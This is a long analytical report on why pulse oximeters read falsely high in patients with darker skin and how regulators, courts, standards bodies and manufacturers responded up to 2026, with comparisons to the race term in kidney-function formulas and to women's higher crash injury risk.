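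Like most others, the sensor uses two LEDs. Khanna and colleagues suggest it may do better because it adjusts the brightness of each LED separately, which keeps the signal strong when pigment absorbs much of the red light. If the result is right, manufacturers can reduce the error considerably without lasers. However, GE HealthCare employees co-wrote the paper, and the analysis left out readings taken during movement or when blood flow was very weak. These are the conditions in which hospital patients deteriorate, and Khanna and colleagues call for studies in clinical care. Masimo has since run such a trial, INSPIRE, which measured participants' skin tone. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the trial's early results showed similar performance across skin tones.

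The laboratory and hospital results are probably compatible. Sjoding told Sulaiman that pigment and poor blood flow may magnify each other's effects, making a difference too small to notice in healthy volunteers serious in very ill patients. This agrees with what Gudelunas and colleagues found in volunteers with weak blood flow. If so, a device could pass a properly conducted test on healthy people and still give inaccurate readings for dark-skinned patients in intensive care.

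### Why subtracting a few points does not repair the reading

An obvious remedy for oximeters that read too high in Black patients is to subtract the average error. In 2005, the UCSF researchers had proposed correction factors or a setting that the user could adjust. Moran-Thomas could not find a device on the market with such a setting. She found textbooks from 2019 that still cited the 1990 study of ventilator patients, in which a reading of 95% in Black patients corresponded to a true value of 92%. Some doctors she spoke to had never heard of this difference. She wondered whether those who had were applying a correction thirty years out of date.

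Correcting readings by race would change the readings of some patients with light skin and miss some with dark skin. Among the patients of Marlar and colleagues, it would have changed the reading of a Black patient with a skin score of 1 but not that of a white patient with a score of 6. South Asian patients with dark skin would also get no correction unless the hospital created a separate one for them.

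Measuring each patient's skin would solve that problem, but the right correction also depends on the oximeter model and the patient's true oxygen level. The devices that Martin and colleagues tested read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high. Subtracting 2 points from the reading would help a dark-skinned patient whose SaO2 is 86%, but it would increase the error for a patient at 97% whose reading is already too low, and might lead to unnecessary oxygen treatment. A doctor would have to know the true SaO2 to choose the right correction, and would then not need the oximeter. Martin and colleagues concluded that their results could not support a single rule for clinicians.

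Subtracting a fixed number from Black patients' readings can correct the average error but not the wider spread of errors. Al-Halawani and colleagues list a study by Burnett's team of about 151,000 readings taken during surgery. The average error was 0.6 points in Black patients and −0.2 in white patients, with standard deviations of 9.1 and 6.3. If errors follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of hospital data, a Black patient whose SaO2 is 87% has a 31% chance of a reading of 92% or more, and a white patient with the same SaO2 has a 20% chance. Subtracting 0.8 points from every Black patient's reading makes the average errors equal but lowers the Black patient's chance only to 28%. Most of the gap in this example therefore comes from the wider spread.

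Using the error found in one blood test to correct a patient's later oximeter readings would be less reliable for Black patients than for white patients. Valbuena and colleagues had records of 3,016 days on which a patient had two pairs of measurements, each consisting of an oximeter reading and a blood test. When the first pair showed no occult hypoxemia, the second pair showed it in 6.5% of cases in Black patients and 2.5% in white patients. The error also varied more between the two pairs in Black patients, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, compared with 4.1 in white patients.

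Medicine's experience of correcting measurements by race is not encouraging. Plaisime describes the spirometer, which measures how well the lungs work. Doctors long used a lower expected value for Black patients, so lungs that would have counted as impaired in a white patient could be considered normal in a Black patient. She points out that during the pandemic, an oximeter could miss a Black patient's low oxygen, and a spirometer could then make the same patient's damaged lungs look healthy during recovery.

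More frequent blood tests would avoid these calculations, but the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *Black People Are Three Times More Likely to Experience Pulse Oximeter Errors* warns against requiring them for Black patients alone. Drawing arterial blood hurts, can cause complications and requires trained staff, so such a rule would replace one racial disadvantage with another. Sjoding now gives a normal reading less weight when a patient is breathing fast or otherwise looks ill. Martin and colleagues likewise advise doctors to pay more attention to trends than to single readings, particularly in patients with darker skin, though people using a fingertip oximeter alone at home have less information to help them interpret a reading.

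## Regulators, courts, standards bodies and manufacturers respond (2021 to 2026)

In February 2021, two months after the Michigan doctors published their study, the FDA warned that pulse oximeters could be less accurate in people with dark skin. The agency took almost four more years to propose stricter tests for manufacturers, and no report of a final version had appeared by early December 2026. Meanwhile, Medtronic and Philips won clearance for oximeters they promoted as accurate across skin tones, although no US rule had required them to change anything.

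### A warning, two panels and a letter

The FDA addressed its 2021 notice to patients and health workers, so it required nothing of manufacturers. On 1 November 2022 the agency took the problem to a panel of outside experts. According to MedTech Dive, it told them there was "mounting evidence" from real-world studies that skin pigmentation could affect the devices' performance. The FDA issued another safety notice that month but left its 2013 testing recommendations in place.

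Exactly a year after the panel met, 25 state attorneys general, led by Rob Bonta of California, wrote to the FDA to demand urgent action (Mintz, 2023). They complained that companies were still selling oximeters without clear warning labels. According to MD+DI's *25 Attorney Generals Write Open Letter to FDA on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy*, they wanted a simple explanation and a pictogram on every oximeter, prescription or over-the-counter, and a letter to doctors about the risk. They also wanted a warning on other products that use oximeter readings, such as diagnostic software. The group wanted stronger guidance too, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Urges FDA to Address Concerns about Dangerous Pulse Oximeter Inaccuracies* (2023). But state attorneys general cannot give orders to a federal agency, and the FDA continued its review.

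A second panel met in February 2024. According to MedTech Dive, its members supported raising the minimum number of people in a test from 10 to 24 and drawing them from across the Monk Skin Tone scale, a set of ten shades developed by Ellis Monk of Harvard. They also thought over-the-counter oximeters should meet the same requirements as prescription ones. Some at the meeting raised the possibility of requiring prominent warnings on devices already on sale that fell short, or even removing them from the market. The FDA planned to publish draft guidance by the end of September 2024 but missed that deadline.

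Some of the delay was justified. The new test required a way to measure skin pigment, and the FDA had never recommended one. It paid for two studies, one in adults and one in patients aged 21 or younger, that helped it choose a method. But the agency could have pressed for a warning on the packaging without that work, since it had known enough to give the public the same warning in 2021.

An independent British review of equity in medical devices reached a similar view in 2024, finding extensive evidence that some technologies, including pulse oximeters, performed worse in patients with darker skin. BioWorld reports that the government promised to tackle potential bias in how companies design devices and how the health service uses them. The promise did not set a new accuracy limit. Britain's regulator already expected oximeters to meet the ISO standard but did not require it, so a stricter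 edition of that standard was a likely route for a new limit to reach British hospitals.

### A lawsuit about labels

Roots Community Health, the Oakland clinic headed by Noha Aboelata, sued in California on 13 November 2023 instead of waiting for the FDA. Roots Community Health Center's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) names thirteen companies, including Masimo, Medtronic, GE HealthCare, several distributors and the pharmacy chains CVS and Walgreens.

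An injured patient would have had trouble proving that a particular false reading caused the injury. Roots based its case on what the companies said about their products. It argued that the oximeters the FDA had cleared were misbranded under California law, which applies to any medical device whose labelling is "false or misleading in any particular". For oximeters the FDA had not cleared, Roots alleged unfair business practices and misleading advertising. It claimed as its own loss the time and money it had spent investigating and publicising the fault.

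The clinic had gone through the manuals. ChoiceMMed and Zewa listed various causes of inaccurate readings but left out dark skin. Masimo gave accuracy figures for healthy adults with "light to dark skin pigmentation", and separate claims for people with weak blood flow. Medtronic and GE HealthCare warned that dark skin could make readings inaccurate. Roots objected that none of the three hospital suppliers explained that readings tend to be too high, or that dark skin can combine with other conditions to make the error worse. The objection is reasonable, because a nurse who knows only that a reading of 93% may be "inaccurate" has no more reason to suspect a true level of 89% than one of 97%.

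Roots wanted the court to stop sales in California until the devices either worked properly on dark skin or carried an adequate warning, and to make the companies inform past customers. Printing a warning costs far less than redesigning an oximeter, so a defendant could satisfy much of this without changing the device. Roots left the oximeters that CVS bought from NuvoMed out of the lawsuit because NuvoMed had stopped distributing them and had put warning labels on the remaining stock.

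Medtronic settled in October 2024 and, according to Roots Community Health, agreed to give its hospital customers in California labels and brochures about falsely high readings in patients with darker skin. The companies did not publish the full terms. The announced terms did not require Medtronic to change the oximeter or to inform hospitals outside California.

The distributors Veridian, Gurin and Zewa had also settled. The case continued against the other defendants, including Masimo, GE HealthCare, CVS and Walgreens. No outcome for them had been widely reported by late 2026.

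### What the FDA proposed

The FDA finally published its draft in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Michael Lipnick, of UCSF's hypoxia laboratory, and colleagues analysed it in a JAMA article, which Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reproduces. The draft raised the recommended number of participants from 10 to 150. It also recommended that at least 25% of participants have dark skin and that at least 30% of the data come from those participants.

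The FDA also wanted manufacturers to grade skin in two ways. Staff compare the participant's forehead with the Monk scale by eye. They also use a spectrophotometer at the place where the sensor sits. From its output they calculate the individual typology angle (ITA), in degrees:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*) × 180 ÷ π

L* is the skin's lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, and b* is how yellow it is. Darker skin has a lower ITA. For example, skin with an L* of 68 and a b* of 14 has an ITA of about 52°, while skin with an L* of 35 and a b* of 12 has one of about −51°.

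To pass, an oximeter has to meet three conditions:

- Its Arms must be below 3 percentage points, and so must the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the range that allows for chance in the choice of participants.
- The difference in bias between people with light and dark skin on the Monk scale must be less than 1.5 points when SaO2 is 85 to 100%, and less than 3.5 points when it is 70 to 85%.
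- The same limits apply to the difference in bias across 100 degrees of ITA, which is roughly the distance between the lightest and darkest skin possible.

The 2013 guidance set no limit on the difference between groups. Under the draft, a 3-point difference would be too large at higher oxygen levels, where doctors make most of their decisions, but acceptable at lower levels.

A device could meet the draft's limits and still put dark-skinned patients at a disadvantage. In English intensive care units, Martin and colleagues found differences of 0.6 to 1.5 points, and miss rates at least twice as high in patients with dark skin. Most of these differences would fall within the limits if the same models performed similarly in a laboratory.

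Manufacturers whose devices passed could state prominently on the label that the device performs comparably across skin tones. The FDA also proposed a public web page listing these devices. It expected some oximeters already on sale to qualify without major changes, so their manufacturers would need to test them properly and publish the results. The agency said it would generally review new labels for these oximeters within 30 days.

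Under the draft, a manufacturer would not have to disclose that its device had failed the test. According to *Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025), the American Medical Association objected and wanted a warning on any oximeter known to be less accurate in some groups. Without one, a buyer could not tell whether an unlabelled device had failed the test or had never been tested. The draft also left out oximeters sold for general wellness or for sports and aviation.

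The FDA marked the draft oximeter guidance "Not for implementation", and a final version would still be a recommendation. The agency took almost six years to finalise the previous guidance. In July 2026 the oximeter guidance was on a list of documents "under construction", according to MedTech Dive. On 1 October the agency published its plans for fiscal 2027. Finalising the oximeter guidance was a second-tier priority, which the FDA completes if resources permit, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The top tier included guidance on surgical robots that the FDA had published in draft the week before.

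### The new international standard and a test of 34 oximeters

ISO finished its own revision first and published it in April 2026 as ISO 80601-2-61:2026. According to the foreword, the main changes are that manufacturers must test more people, with skin tones represented more equally, and must determine differential bias, which the 2017 edition did not require. The foreword also lists a lower limit on Arms, which was previously 4 points. Philips gives the ISO limit as 3%, which is probably the new one.

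ISO defines differential bias as the overall dependence of "participant-specific mean bias" on some factor, here skin pigment. The researcher averages the errors for each person, since each person tends to have their own average error, and then examines how those averages change as skin gets darker.

Manufacturers also have to include accessories in the clinical test. The UCSF experiment of 2007 showed that a good result with one sensor may not predict how the same monitor performs with another.

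How would existing devices do under the new rules? The researchers behind *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* tested 34 common oximeters on healthy adults, lowering their SaO2 to as little as 70%. They started before either revision was public, so they used the criteria that the FDA and ISO had indicated at the time. These are the results for groups of 24 people:

| Criteria | Oximeters that passed, out of 34 |
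|---|---|
| ISO standard, 2017 | 28 |
| FDA guidance, 2013 | 22 |
| Expected ISO standard | 21 |
| Expected FDA guidance | 1 |

Only 11 of the 34 devices read higher in dark skin than in light skin, so at least 22 of the 33 that failed the expected FDA criteria (last row) did so without showing that fault. Some were probably inaccurate in everyone. Others may have failed because 24 people were too few to show that they were accurate enough, and more devices passed when the researchers used larger groups.

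The result suggests that manufacturers can use existing technology to avoid higher readings in dark skin. A hospital could have chosen from 21 models under the expected ISO rules, but only one under the expected FDA rules.

### Objections to the draft

More than 50 organisations and companies commented on the FDA's proposal. The industry groups AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) objected most strongly to the figure of 150 study participants, because the planned edition of the ISO standard recommended only 24. MDMA called the figure arbitrary, claimed that the FDA had derived it from data on one "borderline performing device" and wanted the draft withdrawn. Both groups warned that commercial laboratories could not handle such large studies for the whole US market, and that shortages could follow, particularly of oximeters for newborns. Medtronic wanted the FDA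 to wait for the new ISO standard and follow it closely.

Manufacturers have an obvious interest in cheaper tests, but others also worried about the size of the studies. Lipnick and colleagues thought that perhaps only one or two manufacturers could run such studies soon, and that the market might shrink considerably as a result. Their objection is more persuasive because companies pay Lipnick's laboratory to test oximeters, so larger studies would presumably bring it more work.

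They also pointed out that the right number of participants depends on the device. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the average squared error varies from one participant to another with a standard deviation of 5. With n participants, the upper end of the confidence interval for Arms is then about

√(Arms² + 1.96 × 5 ÷ √n)

A device with an Arms of 2.5 needs about 13 participants to keep this below 3, one with an Arms of 2.8 needs just over 70, and one with an Arms of 2.9 needs nearly 280. A flat minimum of 150 therefore makes the manufacturer of an accurate oximeter test far more people than the limit on Arms requires. Lipnick and colleagues preferred an adaptive design, in which a company could justify a smaller study.

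The larger sample is easier to defend for comparing skin tones. If 25% of participants have dark skin, a study of 24 includes only six such people. Assuming that participants' average errors vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and that everyone else in the study has light skin, the measured difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. That is almost as large as the FDA's limit of 1.5, so a study of 24 could easily pass a device that should fail, or fail one that should pass. With 150 participants, including 38 with dark skin, the margin is about 0.6 points. The industry groups were right that a good device does not need 150 people to prove its overall accuracy, but 24 are too few to measure a difference of this size reliably.

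Cost matters most in poorer countries, where many clinics have no oximeter or rely on inexpensive ones that the FDA has never reviewed. Lipnick and colleagues, including a doctor at Makerere University in Uganda, feared that larger studies would raise prices, slow innovation and reduce access. They also thought dominant manufacturers might test only new models, forcing hospitals to buy expensive upgrades. The FDA's guidance applies only to devices sold in the United States, but the big manufacturers sell the same products worldwide. If prices rose, a clinic with little money might buy a worse oximeter or none, and its dark-skinned patients could be less safe.

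AdvaMed also argued that if medical device tests become too expensive, companies can avoid them by calling their home oximeters wellness gadgets. Cheaper tests are one way to close this loophole. Another, which AdvaMed and MDMA themselves suggested, is to clearly label oximeters that are not meant for medical use.

Other critics thought the draft was too weak. Lipnick and colleagues calculated that a company could meet the recommendations with objectively dark skin in just 12.5% of participants, or about 19 out of 150, because at least 25% have to be dark on the Monk scale but only a little over half of those need an ITA below −50. They wanted the FDA to define light, medium and dark skin by ITA, as ISO was planning to do.

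They were also worried about the common laboratory practice of warming volunteers' hands before a test, which improves blood flow and strengthens the signal. Some data suggest that this can hide differences between skin tones. Weak blood flow seems to make the error worse in dark skin, so a test on warm hands may leave out the patients most at risk. The FDA proposed that manufacturers report the strength of the pulse signal, but did not tell them to stop warming hands.

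According to Legal Newsline, California's attorney general wanted tests in real-world settings where low blood oxygen is common. Lipnick and colleagues saw the value of such trials but noted that well-equipped hospitals have few patients whose oxygen stays both low and stable. They suggested instead making laboratory test conditions more like those in hospitals. This would be quicker than a hospital trial and directly address the problem of warm hands.

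### Why buyers put little pressure on manufacturers

Hospitals that wanted an oximeter with a small differential bias had no reliable way to find one. Most of the FDA's public summaries did not mention skin colour, and manufacturers chose which studies to advertise. Medtronic's *Engineering a more equitable future for patients* claims that Nellcor oximeters are more accurate than Masimo's in patients with dark skin. According to a footnote, the claim comes from a study of 146 healthy people that was not designed to compare the two brands. That study used the Nellcor N-595, which had the largest gap between dark and light skin of the three devices that UCSF tested in 2005. Masimo challenges all manufacturers to "raise the bar" and supports larger and more diverse studies.

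In the trial by Pologe and colleagues, Medtronic and Masimo could each find a figure in their favour. Medtronic's device had a slightly lower Arms in dark skin, while Masimo's had a much smaller difference between dark and light skin. A purchasing manager would have to know which figure mattered and find it for every model on offer. The FDA's proposed web page would make this easier, but Lipnick and colleagues advise hospitals to use it with caution because a laboratory result may not hold for sick patients.

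Companies also had legal reasons to say little. If a manual stated plainly that a device read too high in dark skin, a patient suing over late treatment could use it as evidence, and rival salespeople could use it too. A vague warning offered little protection, since Roots sued Medtronic despite the note about dark skin in its manual. Fixing the device could also look like an admission that the old one was faulty. A company can be frank more easily when it has a replacement to sell. When Medtronic announced its new oximeter in June 2026, it said the industry knew that performance "has historically varied" with skin tone, among other factors.

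Replacing the equipment is also slow. Oximeters are often part of a larger patient monitor, and GE HealthCare and Mindray build Medtronic's technology into theirs. Some GE HealthCare monitors let the hospital choose between Masimo's, Medtronic's and GE's own oximetry, but changing the technology across a whole hospital is a bigger decision than buying new finger clips. Products also stay on the market for a long time. When Philips applied for clearance of its new sensor, it used for comparison a sensor with the same model number and a clearance number from 2006.

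Sales figures show little sign that buyers punished manufacturers for the fault. According to MedTech Dive, Medtronic's Nellcor sales grew by a mid-teens percentage in the last quarter the company had reported before the new device's clearance. Many things affect sales, but demand for the existing products was strong more than five years after the hospital study.

### The devices cleared in 2026

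Philips received clearance for its new finger clip on 29 May 2026. The FDA's summary (2026) shows that the company changed fairly little. It moved the LED and light detector slightly, made the clip from a more matte and opaque material, and used a different calibration curve that was already in some of its other sensors. The clip still uses red and infrared light.

Philips claims an Arms of 1.6%, and says that accuracy varied by less than 0.5% between people with light and dark skin at an SaO2 of 85 to 100%. Those are good results if they hold up in patients, but the volunteers were healthy, and the second figure excludes SaO2 below 85%, where earlier experiments found the largest errors. The FDA's summary gives only an overall Arms of 3% or less in what Philips calls a "large and diverse" group. It omits the number of participants and separate results for dark skin, so buyers in 2026 still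 had to rely on Philips for those figures.

Medtronic announced its clearance on 8 June. Its new processor, Nell-EQ, calculates readings using optical information about the individual patient as well as the usual ratio of red to infrared light, according to Innolitics' *Capnostream™35 Portable Respiratory Monitor (PM35MN)*, which reproduces an FDA record for a monitor containing the processor. If it works as described, Nell-EQ seems to be the kind of corrected calculation that Tobin and Jubran found missing in 2022.

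Medtronic (2026) had reported in January that, with a range of sensors already on sale, the new processor was more accurate than the FDA's draft required. The principal investigator works at the company's laboratory. The FDA record describes tests across skin-tone groups and gives an accuracy within 2.0% Arms. This error is well below the usual limit, but it does not rule out a difference between groups. For example, a device with a bias of 1.6 points and a standard deviation of 1.2 in dark skin has an Arms of 2.0. If its bias in light skin were 0.1 points, it would pass there too, and the differential bias would be 1.5 points.

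The two changes could reach hospitals at different speeds. Philips's improvement is in a clip that plugs into compatible Philips monitors. Nell-EQ is a circuit board, so a hospital would probably have to upgrade or replace its Nellcor equipment. In June and July, both companies expected to start selling their products within months.

Masimo, by contrast, maintained that its oximeters had no meaningful bias to correct. On 17 October, Masimo (2026) announced the clearance of smartSET, its new oximetry technology, which it called a "breakthrough innovation" that would help improve outcomes for critical patients. The headline did not mention skin tone. According to Masimo, an earlier clearance in June, also based on smartSET, was for detecting when opioids are slowing a patient's breathing. Neither announcement is good evidence that smartSET corrects bias in readings from patients with dark skin.

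The company's main evidence that it did not need one comes from the INSPIRE trial. Medical Economics reports an Arms of 1.47% in the first 50 of 502 planned hospital patients, with no meaningful difference between light and dark skin. Nearly 40% of the samples came from periods of weak blood flow, which made the test harder than one on healthy volunteers with warm hands. But 50 patients are too few to rule out a modest difference. Even if half had dark skin and half had light skin, and the errors had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, a sample this small would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.1 points or more. The full trial should give a much clearer answer.

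### What moved the manufacturers

There was no binding rule to force these changes, and the new ISO standard came too late to prompt them. By April 2026, Philips had already applied for clearance and Medtronic had presented its results.

Companies knew roughly what was coming. Manufacturers had taken part in revising the ISO standard, and the FDA had been discussing larger and more diverse studies in public since 2022. According to the clearance summary, Philips tested its sensor "with consideration to" the guidance and standard it expected. Medtronic compared its results with the FDA's draft a year after the draft came out. The prospect of new rules seems to have influenced how both companies tested their devices, even though the FDA had not finished its own.

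The draft is less likely to have prompted the work. Philips told MedTech Dive that it began checking its sensors after the pandemic brought attention to skin pigmentation, and that its improvements were under way before the draft. A company has reason to present a repair as its own idea, but the dates fit Philips's account. 510k Database's *K252821 Reusable Adult SpO2 Clip Sensor (3m) (M1196A)* (2026) shows that the FDA received the application on 4 September 2025, eight months after the draft. Eight months would have been quick for a redesign and a large study on volunteers, though perhaps possible given how little Philips changed.

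The lawsuit is a better explanation for Medtronic's labels than for the new devices. Philips redesigned its sensor although Roots had not sued it, and Masimo, which was a defendant, continued to defend its existing technology. The threat of further claims may still have made a corrected device more attractive to Medtronic, which worked on Nell-EQ during the case or soon afterwards. In 2025 the FDA gave the processor a special designation for devices that it reasonably expects to be safer than those already on the market.

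The first pressure on manufacturers was publicity about harm to patients. Reports of the error had been available to them since 1990, and UCSF confirmed it under controlled conditions in 2005, but neither result led to a comparable round of new products. After the hospital study of 2020, doctors, journalists and state officials began asking about skin tone, and regulators took up the issue. This publicity is the most plausible reason that Philips and Medtronic started when they did, although three companies are too few to separate its effect from that of other events in those years.

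Competition probably helped once the subject was public. Medtronic and Masimo are close rivals, and Medtronic was already advertising its accuracy in dark skin before it had a corrected device. The FDA's draft guidance let it make a more convincing claim. In Medtronic (2026), the company's investigator said that the new processor exceeded both the existing guidance and the "more-inclusive" draft, which no manufacturer had to follow at the time.

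## Two other long-known failures: the race term in kidney tests and crash protection for women (1999 to 2026)

The pulse oximeter's history cannot show how much publicity, competition and the prospect of new rules each influenced the manufacturers, because all three arrived within a few years. Two other long-known faults are useful comparisons because they turned out differently. From 1999, the standard formula for estimating kidney function adjusted the result upward for Black patients, which could delay the start of their waiting time for a transplant. The US transplant network banned the adjustment from its rules in 2022 and then ordered hospitals to claim back the waiting time that affected patients had lost. Women have long been more likely than men to die or be injured in comparable car crashes. That gap has narrowed in newer cars, but in 2026 US regulators were still preparing a crash-test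 dummy based on women's bodies.

### A multiplier for Black patients

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly takes hours, so laboratories usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Failing kidneys remove less creatinine, so its level rises. Muscular people also produce more of it, so the formula used to calculate the estimated GFR (eGFR) has to account for differences between patients.

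In 1999 the kidney specialist Andrew Levey and colleagues published a formula fitted to 1,628 people with chronic kidney disease, about one in eight of them Black. At the same creatinine level, age and sex, measured GFR was higher on average in the Black participants. The team therefore multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.18, and suggested that greater muscle mass might explain the difference. A 2009 successor, known as CKD-EPI, reduced the multiplier to 1.159. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it works like this:

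eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

A 45-year-old white man with a creatinine level of 3.8 gets an estimate of 18.0 millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size. A Black man of the same age and creatinine level gets 18.0 × 1.159, or 20.9.

Patients who are not yet on dialysis start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney when their GFR falls to 20 or below, and waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets the next one. The white man could start at once. The Black man had to wait until his unadjusted estimate fell to 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159). If his kidneys lost 2 units of function a year, he would start about 16 months after a white man whose kidneys were failing at the same rate.

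Manufacturers had left skin colour out of the oximeter's calculation, but the kidney researchers deliberately included race to make their estimate more accurate. Their multiplier has the same weakness as the race correction that some doctors considered for oximeters: it uses race to stand in for a physical trait that varies from person to person. Doctors can't tell much about how much muscle a patient has from a box marked "Black" on a form.

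### The replacement and its critics

Some hospitals dropped the multiplier on their own, including Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston in 2017. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force in the summer of 2020, during the same protests that drew attention to the oximeter. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* reports that in 2021 the two organizations recommended a new CKD-EPI formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex. The new formula gives both men in the example a result of 19.1, so both qualify.

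The new formula did not simply remove an error. Its developers compared the old and new estimates with measured GFR and published the typical (median) errors, in millilitres per minute, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
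| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

These figures are the strongest scientific argument against the change. The difference in error between the two groups, called differential bias, was 3.2 units with the old formula and 7.5 with the new one, so the new formula is worse on the measure that regulators now want for oximeters. It is about as far off in Black patients as the old one, but in the opposite direction, and it is further off in everyone else.

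Whether that matters depends on the decision. An estimate that is too low can get a patient to a specialist or onto the transplant waiting list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce a chemotherapy dose, withhold a drug that requires healthy kidneys, or turn away a potential kidney donor. An estimate that is too high in white patients may delay their care, as the old formula did for Black patients.

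Critics also pointed out that the difference in creatinine is real, at least on average in American studies. Chi-yuan Hsu and colleagues reported in 2021 that it remained after they allowed for body composition and other likely causes, so muscle mass doesn't seem to account for all of it. But studies in several African countries found the estimates more accurate without the multiplier, which suggests that it described the American participants rather than Black people in general.

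Hsu's team found that much of the dispute could be avoided by using cystatin C, another substance in the blood, whose level depends less on muscle. Estimates based on cystatin C without race were about as accurate as creatinine estimates that included race. The 2021 task force recommended using cystatin C more widely, particularly to confirm important results. The test costs more than the creatinine test, and fewer laboratories offer it.

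The case for removing the multiplier is therefore stronger for some uses than for others. It is fairly strong for the waiting list, because the old formula tended to make Black patients look healthier than they were, which delayed their joining the list. The errors in the table are only a rough guide to what happens near the threshold of 20, because they come from people across the whole range of kidney function, most of them well above that level.

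### Giving back the waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the US waiting list, and transplant hospitals must follow its policies. Its board voted on 27 June 2022 to prohibit formulas with a race term, and the ban took effect a month later. OPTN describes the ban as prospective. It protected patients who joined the list later but did not help those the multiplier had already delayed.

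The network's committees then proposed a remedy for people already waiting. The board approved it unanimously on 5 December 2022, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, and it took effect on 5 January 2023. UNOS, the non-profit that ran the network for the government, explains in *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* that every kidney program had to identify Black candidates whose starting date relied on the old formula, work out whether they should have qualified sooner, and apply for the missing time on their behalf.

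Programs had to finish the review by 3 January 2024. UNOS's *Implementation notice* says they also had to write to all their listed candidates before and after the review, and certify to the network that they had done so. A hospital that did nothing would therefore have been easy to spot, unlike a manufacturer that ignored the FDA's 2013 advice on oximeters.

More than 21,000 people gained waiting time, an average of just over a year and a half each, according to the American Kidney Fund. That is close to the 16 months in the example, though kidneys fail at very different speeds. The gain in transplants was smaller. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports that Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues examined more than 180,000 transplant records and found that the policy was associated with higher transplant rates among Black patients. The American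 Kidney Fund puts the increase at about five transplants for every 1,000 listings.

The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in those years may have contributed. The order also did not increase the supply of kidneys, so moving one candidate forward delays others. A one-time credit can raise a group's transplant rate only for a while, and ConsultantLive's headline already described transplant rates as declining.

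### How much more dangerous is a crash for a woman?

More men than women die on American roads, but men also have more of the fatal crashes. To find out what sex itself contributes, researchers compare people in the same vehicle. In the double-pair method, they first take crashes in which a woman drove with a man beside her, and divide the number of drivers who died by the number of passengers who died. They do the same for male drivers with male passengers, then divide the first ratio by the second:

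R = (female drivers' deaths ÷ their passengers' deaths) ÷ (male drivers' deaths ÷ their passengers' deaths)

If 120 female drivers and 100 of their passengers died, while 100 male drivers and 100 of their passengers died, R would be 1.2, meaning that women had a 20% higher risk of dying. The researchers don't need to know the crash speeds because the passenger deaths indicate how severe the crashes were.

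Leonard Evans published a comparison of this kind in 2001. In 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US car safety standards, used data on deaths from 1975 to 2010 to estimate the extra risk for women at 17.0%, give or take 1.5 points. It found a wider gap among young adults and a much narrower one among older people.

The gap seemed larger for injuries. Forman, Poplin and colleagues (2019), in *Automobile injury trends in the contemporary fleet*, studied people wearing seat belts in frontal crashes between 1998 and 2015, adjusting for the change in speed, age, height, body mass index and the age of the car design. Women's odds of a serious injury were 73% higher than men's, according to the University of Virginia, where the research was done. The odds are the number of people with the injury divided by the number without it, so for rare injuries they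 are nearly the same as the risk.

Campaigners have cited the 17% and 73% figures ever since, sometimes for claims the figures don't support. In *Fischer Reintroduces She DRIVES Act to Improve Passenger Vehicle Safety*, Senator Deb Fischer blames outdated testing standards for women's 17% higher risk of death. The 2013 comparison measured the difference in risk but not its cause. Most of the cars in it were old, and Noh, Atwood and colleagues (2022) note in *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* that 78% had no airbags.

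### Smaller cars and different crashes

Men and women also tend to drive different vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reported in *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021) that more than 20% of the men in its crash data were in pickups, compared with less than 5% of the women. Even within the same class, men tended to crash in heavier vehicles, which protect their occupants better. When one vehicle hit another in the side or rear, men were also more likely to be driving the striking vehicle, which is the safer one to be in.

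The underlying study is Brumbelow and Jermakian's *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*. It compared women and men first in all frontal crashes, then only in those where the airbag inflated and that involved either one vehicle or two vehicles whose size and weight would have made little difference. Women's odds of at least a moderate injury, such as a broken bone or concussion, were 3.1 times men's in the first comparison and 2.2 times men's in the second. For serious injuries, such as a collapsed lung, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 0.98, or practically no difference.

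Leg injuries were the main exception, as women were still more than two and a half times as likely as men to have a moderate one. Vehicle choice therefore seems to explain much of the gap in serious injuries, but not the gap in moderate leg injuries such as broken ankles.

A more recent IIHS study, *Comparison of male and female SUV-driver injury rates in similar crashes*, came close to a like-for-like comparison by including only belted SUV drivers in head-on crashes, in 13 states from 2017 to 2023. Women were 17% more likely than men to die or suffer a serious injury. When the other vehicle was also an SUV, the difference was 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% lower to 28% higher. The 20% difference for injuries of any severity was clearer.

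NHTSA's researchers were less convinced that the gap mostly disappears. *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026) analysed a national sample of crashes from 2000 to 2022, allowing for up to 23 other factors, including seat belt use and the weight of both vehicles. It compared women's and men's odds of 25 kinds of injury in six kinds of crash. Women had significantly higher odds in 39 of the 150 comparisons, and men in none. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce about four significant results in each direction, so a real difference is hard to doubt.

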